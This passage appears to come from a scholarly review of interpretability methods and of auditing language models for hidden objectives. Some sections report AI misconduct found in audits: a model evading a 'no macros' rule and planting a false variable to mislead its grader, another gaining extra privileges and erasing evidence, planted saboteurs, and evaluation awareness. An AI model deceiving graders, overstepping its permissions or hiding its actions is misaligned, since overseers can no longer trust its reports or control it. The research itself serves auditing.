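- **Independence.** The check must be able to prove the description wrong, and the verbalizer's training must not have been able to adapt to it. They suggest testing a sample of claims by changing the model's internal state.
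- **Reference.** A description may be caused by a state without being about what that state does. They would print the words that identify a state separately from the words that explain it, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports.
- **Stakes.** The more a mistake would cost, the more testing a claim needs. For an audit, claims about what a state does should pass an intervention test before they enter the record. Developers should also publish how often descriptions are wrong about the source text, as a lower bound on the risk of error in claims that nobody can check.

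The last suggestion is prudent, but the figure is not a lower bound, because a verbalizer could make fewer errors about a model's processing than about the names in a text. Nobody has measured how often verbalizers make errors about a model's processing.

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test some descriptions by intervention. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the ending, which should not have happened if the state at the line break had nothing to do with the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this and attribute the evidence to the intervention, since the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading description that led to the same activation. They also recommend editing as a test that takes little effort. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support that claim. If the reconstruction changes,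 researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

The two sides disagree more about cases where a decisive test is hard to find. One such case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of transcripts did. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away.

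Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing the artificial style of a prompt would respond in the same way, and they are right that these experiments do not establish a belief. A developer checking whether test results will carry over to ordinary use has reason to worry if the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use in any way, so whether it holds a belief hardly matters for that purpose. The question matters a great deal for the claim that the model behaved well *because* it thought someone was watching.

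### The hidden objective again, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the planted objective. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the Oxford documents, and gave these tools to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Agents with the autoencoder did not reliably do better than agents without it. A successful agent typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

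The result is impressive, but the audit was easier than auditing an unknown model would be, because the researchers chose the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a bias feature. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had to try several layers, at considerable cost.

The verbalizer was also a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It may have detected a recipe with chocolate in the activation and supplied the explanation from that knowledge. Kumar and Ahuja found a similar problem with concept-based explanations, where a flexible surrogate recovered the right labels even from random directions. A useful control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from the unaltered Haiku as it reads the same recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned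 reward-model bias, that would be evidence that the bias came from the verbalizer's weights, and the descriptions would be a poor guide to what the activation contains.

This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to learn that something is wrong, since the verbalizer's knowledge came from the altered model. The grading reflected this, counting a report as a success if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. To establish that the model had a goal, a report would also have to show that it acted on this knowledge in order to get a high score.

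### What a planted objective can prove

Planting a hidden objective in a model lets researchers measure how often a method finds it. It also shows that a failed search can be weak evidence that no objective exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective and uses a method that would find one 42% of the time. Even if the method never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 6%.

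Measuring false alarms requires testing a method on models with no planted objective. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models as controls. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither control. With so few models, the true rates remain uncertain. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear two out of two about as often. The saboteurs also had not learned to hide what they were doing.

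Success in finding planted objectives carries over to other models only if their objectives resemble the planted ones. The Oxford documents named Haiku's objective and described it in plain English, which may be why it could be detected with both a transcoder feature and an NLA. An objective that emerged during reinforcement learning might have no such text describing it. It could be spread over many features, or take a form that a verbalizer cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this last possibility. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also warns that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative of real ones.

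The planted answer is also less certain than it looks. Researchers know which documents they wrote and which replies they rewarded, but they have to infer what the model learned from held-out tests. The Llama model trained only by imitation generalised worse, despite having the same documents in its training data. Haiku's recommendation of chocolate seems to have come mostly from a habit.

When nobody has planted an objective in the model, the auditor also does not know whether there is one to find. If one description in 100 wrongly mentioned concealment, an auditor who read 1,000 descriptions would find about ten suspicious passages in a harmless model.

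### Readings from Anthropic's own audits

The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 describes experiments with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how NLAs contributed to the same assessment.

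Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples, so the finding does not depend on the accuracy of the descriptions.

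In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The timing supports that conclusion, but the evidence would be stronger if they had also shown that NLAs detect planned deception at earlier tokens when it occurs.

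The most worrying example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, while the model's written output contained none of this reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing describe a similar case, in which an early version of the model gained extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA descriptions described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

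Anyone who reads the script can confirm that the variable was false, but the motive is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up this case with the odd-number experiment, which used a different model and a much simpler task. A more direct test would be to edit the grader out of the description, steer Mythos Preview with the difference, and see whether it still adds the false variable.

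## Which tests show that a mechanism is shared

Researchers who studied the model with the planted objective could change its activations, search its training data and compare their findings with the objective they had chosen. Most people who use a surrogate have far less access and information. The table compares the main cases by the evidence available and the strongest kind of claim that evidence supported.

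| Surrogate | Fitted to | Shares with the original by construction | Did anyone intervene on the original? | Was the true mechanism known? | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's linear model | Outputs on altered copies of one input | Nothing internal | On inputs only | Only for test classifiers that people could read | Dependence |
| Distilled student | The teacher's outputs | Sometimes its design or starting weights | Yes, on internal states | No | Mechanism, in outline |
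| Tiny network for one animal | The animal's choices | Nothing internal | Only through the rewards in the task | Only for simulated learners | Dependence |
| Centaur | People's choices | Nothing internal | Only through the design of the tasks | No | Output |
| Transcoder replacement model | Inputs and outputs of each MLP | All other parts of the original | Yes, on internal states | Only for toy networks | Mechanism, for single steps on particular prompts |
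| Open model for a closed one | Nothing in the original | Similar design and training text | On prompts only | No | Dependence, in part |
| Fitted reward or utility function | Choices or other outputs | Nothing internal | On prompts only | Only the training reward, in some tests | Output |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations at one layer | Starts from copies of the original's weights | Yes, on internal states | Only the planted objective, in one model | Mechanism, for a few edited states |

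In all three cases where the evidence supported a shared mechanism, researchers had changed the original's internal states. Those surrogates were also the most similar to their originals, so the table alone cannot show whether the intervention or the similarity explains the stronger evidence. The swap of Texas for California suggests that the intervention does, because Claude 3.5 Haiku itself produced the new answer.

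Nobody knew the mechanism of a large original independently, so recovery tests had to use simulated learners or toy networks.

### Inferences from a stand-in

The philosopher Chris Swoyer (1991) used the term "surrogative reasoning" for reaching conclusions about one thing by reasoning about another that represents it. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses a condition that Roman Frigg and James Nguyen draw from this idea, that users must be able to make claims about a model's target by investigating the model. For example, someone who measures 3 centimetres between two towns on a 1:100,000 map can claim that the towns are 3 kilometres apart. Frigg and Nguyen treat the scale as part of a key, a rule for turning facts about the model into claims about the target. The claims may be false, since an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city.

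In a decision tree trained on a network's answers, each label stands for the same label in the network, but nobody has specified which part of the network a branch stands for. A transcoder corresponds to the original more fully because each of its decoder vectors is a direction in the original's activations. A claim about a feature is therefore definite enough to test.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval divides accounts of inferences from a model to its target into two groups. Substantive accounts justify these inferences by a relation between model and target, such as similarity. Deflationary accounts appeal only to the practices by which a scientific community justifies its inferences. Kieval writes about neural networks as models of the world, and objects that scientists often apply a network's predictions to the world without interpreting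 any of the network's parts. Kieval proposes building knowledge of the target into the network's design. Per-layer transcoders do something similar, because each must compute a layer's MLP output from that layer's input, as the original does.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes a mechanism as consisting of parts, their activities and their organisation. Investigators break a task into smaller operations and then locate each operation in a part of the system. A surrogate can suggest the operations, but finding the parts requires access to the original. Rabiza's example is a group at OpenAI that traced how an image classifier detects curves, from simple filters through short lines to full curves, and then built the inferred algorithm into a new network from scratch.

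### Comparing mechanisms where they are likely to differ

Biologists have a similar problem when they use animals to learn about people. An experiment on rats is a good guide to people only if the relevant mechanisms are alike. But if establishing this required full knowledge of the human mechanism, the experiment would be unnecessary. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

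Steel proposes working out the mechanism in the animal and then comparing the species only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Late stages are especially useful because any earlier difference that affects the result must show up there too. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, which causes liver cancer in rats at doses that mice resist. The liver converts aflatoxin into a reactive form that damages DNA, and mice are unusually good at neutralising that form before it can do damage. Researchers can therefore concentrate on how well human livers neutralise it and how much DNA damage results, and on these points people are more like rats than mice.

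The same advice helps when comparing language models. The open models in the BoolQ experiments had similar attention but often differed in whether deleting a sentence moved their activations towards "true" or "false", so investigators should compare the direction of that movement. They know that the direction varies only because they compared several open models, just as biologists know which stages vary from studying several species.

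If the late stages of a mechanism match in two species, a toxin may well have the same effect in both. But Steel's shortcut of comparing only those stages doesn't show that the whole mechanism is shared, because different early processes could lead to the same late stage.

In *Model Organisms Are Not (Theoretical) Models* (2015), Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie distinguish two kinds of inference. A theorist who models predators and prey with equations relies on explicit analogies between the equations and the animals. A biologist who studies fruit flies treats them as specimens of a wider class and extrapolates to other members, often based on shared ancestry.

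A decision tree fitted to a network is like the equations, while Llama 3.1 standing in for Llama 3.3 is more like the fruit fly. Successive versions of a language model seem to be a counterexample to Levy and Currie's view that the second kind of inference is unique to biology, since one version starts from the other's weights. The subliminal learning experiments on Pythia also suggest that ancestry matters, since a preference passed far more reliably between models that started from the same pretrained model than between models trained separately.

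AI researchers also call a language model with a planted objective a "model organism". By Levy and Currie's account, such a model is a specimen only if planted and accidental objectives belong to the same class.

### True causes and useful simplifications

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes James Woodward's view that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened otherwise. A surrogate whose internal causes differ from the original's can wrongly predict what happens when someone changes the original.

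Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a similar standard to neural networks. Their best argument compares a network with an oracle. People who know only that an oracle has been right before have to trust its record, but if they know how it reaches its answers, they can judge whether the method will work in a new case. The record helps least when conditions have changed, which is often when people most need an explanation.

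Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's at each layer, over a stated set of inputs. The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network would pass this test even though it skipped a step, so the definition should also require the explanation to compute each state from the same earlier states as the network does. This requirement would fit their view that interpretability should seek causal explanations.

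Páez defends simpler surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, by comparing them with toy models in science, such as Boyle's law. These surrogates describe what a network computes and leave out its algorithm. Users show that they understand the network by using it well and drawing correct inferences about it. Experiments with users are needed to determine how small a tree must be to support this understanding.

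The strongest argument on this side is a dilemma that Oh takes from Beisbart and Räz. A completely true account of a network with billions of weights would be too complex for anyone to grasp, so any account people can use must simplify. Requiring complete truth would also rule out attribution graphs, because researchers typically prune about nine-tenths of the nodes from these graphs.

Sullivan adds that people can learn from a model without understanding its inner workings, provided they have enough evidence connecting it to what they want to explain. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". A surrogate for a classifier involves two links, one from the surrogate to the classifier and another from the classifier to the world. Oh mainly defends inferences about the world, like the one in the diabetes example, but someone who wants to know about the classifier needs evidence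 for the first link.

Much of the dispute therefore comes from people asking different questions. The rest depends on whether a simplification changes the answer to the question being asked. Boyle's law ignores the attraction between gas molecules, but at low pressure, accounting for it hardly changes the predicted volume. The 15-test decision tree for "is the sum more than 1?" likewise predicts most answers correctly. But if the question is whether the network compares the first number with 0.5, the tree gives the wrong answer. Woodward's standard is the right one for claims about mechanism, because those claims are about the steps. A pruned attribution graph can still meet that standard for the connections that remain.

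### Swapping an intermediate value

If explanations have to be true of the original's causes, intervening on the original looks like the natural test. The theory of causal abstraction defines what passing would mean. According to Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm if someone can translate the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's so that

τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

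where τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

One algorithm for adding three digits a, b and c uses three variables, S = a + b, C = c and T = S + C. For the digits 1, 2 and 4, S is 3 and T is 7. For 5, 3 and 1, S is 8 and T is 9. If someone runs the algorithm on 1, 2 and 4 but replaces S with its value from the other run, T becomes 8 + 4, or 12. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they can try the same swap in a network.

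| Hidden units | Output | Units for 1, 2, 4 | Units for 5, 3, 1 | Output after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b and c | Sum of the units | 3 and 4 | 8 and 1 | 12, if the first unit is swapped |
| a and b + c | Sum of the units | 1 and 6 | 5 and 4 | 11 or 5 for one unit, 9 for both |

Both networks add correctly, but only the network in the top row behaves like the algorithm when someone swaps a value. No translation of the other network's units at this layer could make it match the algorithm, because those units do not determine S. The units are 1 and 6 for both the digits 1, 2, 4 and the digits 1, 4, 2, but S is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second.

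The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A high score alone does not show where in the network a variable is, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about causal abstraction in general.

Trained networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron. Geiger and his co-authors describe a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. The pairs counted as "same" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not find the results for each pair in any group of neurons, but they found them after rotating the space of activations, which describes the same activations along new axes. A reversible function that redescribes activations in this way is called an alignment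 map.

### Too many explanations

The choice of map matters a great deal. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that for every possible output each layer has some activation that would produce it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

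An unrestricted map can do the computing itself. It can recover the input from the activations and calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. When the investigator swaps that value for another, the map can produce an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The investigator then credits the network with steps that the map performed.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. Their task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". With a flexible map, Pythia models with random, untrained weights scored 100% on interchange interventions. If untrained networks pass as easily as trained ones, passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

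Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, an ordinary physical object implements almost any computation. One common reply was that the object must also have the right causal structure. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement is still too weak if any mapping between the object's states and the computation's states is allowed.

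A strict mapping does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations for toy XOR networks, even though they required each logic gate to correspond to particular neurons. As they widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they interpreted sub-networks, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started from candidate algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

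Some of these explanations may be harmless variants. Méloux and his co-authors point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different quantities but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations of it. That is harder for an auditor who has to report which part of a model produces a behaviour.

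In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would file the same description of a model under the European Union's AI Act. The study ran circuit discovery, which looks for the sub-network behind a behaviour, on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a description. Two descriptions chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common description attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

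Part of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the description, 27% of pairs still disagreed about whether early, middle or late layers were responsible. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time, so the method did find something, but less than a reader of a single analysis would assume. The study covers one small model and one task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) traces similar instability to the measured effect of a single component, which varies a great deal from input to input. Circuit discovery then amplifies this variation.

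### Restricting the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the experiments with Pythia, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained. A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence than a high score with a flexible one.

This restriction assumes that networks store the relevant values linearly, but they don't always. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using each symbol's magnitude to encode its position. A linear search could miss a mechanism that uses this code. Sutter and his colleagues call this a dilemma, because searching a narrow class of maps can miss real mechanisms, while searching a broad class can find mechanisms anywhere. They offer no general rule for choosing between the two.

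The map must also work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names, and it failed when they tested it on different names. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this point. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map that gives control over it, but they add that a true claim of this kind may not explain much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in cases nobody has examined.

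A child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces might do so by checking each pair and comparing the results. The same method should then work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, this explanation was too broad. In work on language models, finding a variable with linear maps helped to predict performance on variants of a task, such as asking whether a price lies in a given range after changing the currency.

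This reply gives the claim content again, but it makes implementation a matter of degree. An algorithm explains a network's behaviour on the inputs where the map keeps working, and investigators have to find out how wide that range is.

### Linear maps that pass for the wrong reason

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead as well. A third network for adding digits illustrates the problem. Its hidden units are a + b + c and a + b − c, and its output is just the first unit. Half the sum of the units is S, and half their difference is C, so a simple linear map recovers both variables. For the digits 1, 2 and 4, the units are 7 and −1. If S is replaced with 8 and C stays at 4, the map changes the units to 12 and 4, and the network outputs 12, as the algorithm requires.

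This works for every pair of inputs, including new ones, even though the network adds all three digits at once and never uses a + b as a separate step. The map gets the value of S from the second unit and connects it to the first unit, which controls the output. Deleting the second unit would not change any of the network's answers.

Sutter, Yao and their co-authors call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever a layer has a direction that separates inputs cleanly enough by some property and another that steers the output. To demonstrate this, they chose a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one. They found a linear map in Pythia-1B through which changing the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb.

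Their other case is more worrying because the mechanism was plausible. A model that adds 27 and 64 might store a carry variable, which records whether the last digits sum to more than 9. Replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map that reliably produced such changes in Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who stopped there would have reported that the model uses a carry variable.

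They then moved the model's activations around the two-dimensional space they had found with the map. Sums with and without a carry lay in separate regions, but moving an activation from one region to the other did not change the answer. The answer changed only when they moved the activation at right angles to the line between the two regions. In a control case, where the model does match a verb to a singular or plural subject, the singular sentences lay in the region that produced singular verbs.

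Removing both dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing two random dimensions did. This suggests that the model does not need them to add, although other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one. The researchers could also connect the same carry information to changes other than 10, which a real carry would never produce.

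Researchers disagree about whether using an idle direction makes an explanation false. In an earlier exchange recounted by Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, and Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. The dispute is easier to settle for a particular claim. The carry experiment supports the claim that changing these activations changes the answer, but the experiment with right angles counts heavily against the claim that Llama normally adds by using this carry record.

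### Searching where the mechanism is absent

All these results make it important to know how often a search reports a mechanism in a network that lacks it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they ran so many comparisons without correcting for chance, the standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. As an equivalent control for AI, the paper recommends running the same method on a network with randomised weights.

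A random network is easy to build as a control but is often too weak. It would have exposed the flexible maps that Sutter and his colleagues tested on Pythia, but it might miss a parasite feature, which can depend on directions that only a trained network has. The paper therefore also suggests using partly trained networks and networks with only some parts randomised. For the carry claim, the best control would be a set of trained networks that add by a known method that doesn't use a carry.

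Suppose researchers built 20 such networks and the search wrongly reported a carry in four of them. Even if the search always found a carry where one existed, a positive result for Llama would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, which would raise the probability that Llama uses a carry from 0.5 to 0.83. The probability would rise further if removing the carry record broke addition in Llama but in few of those four networks.
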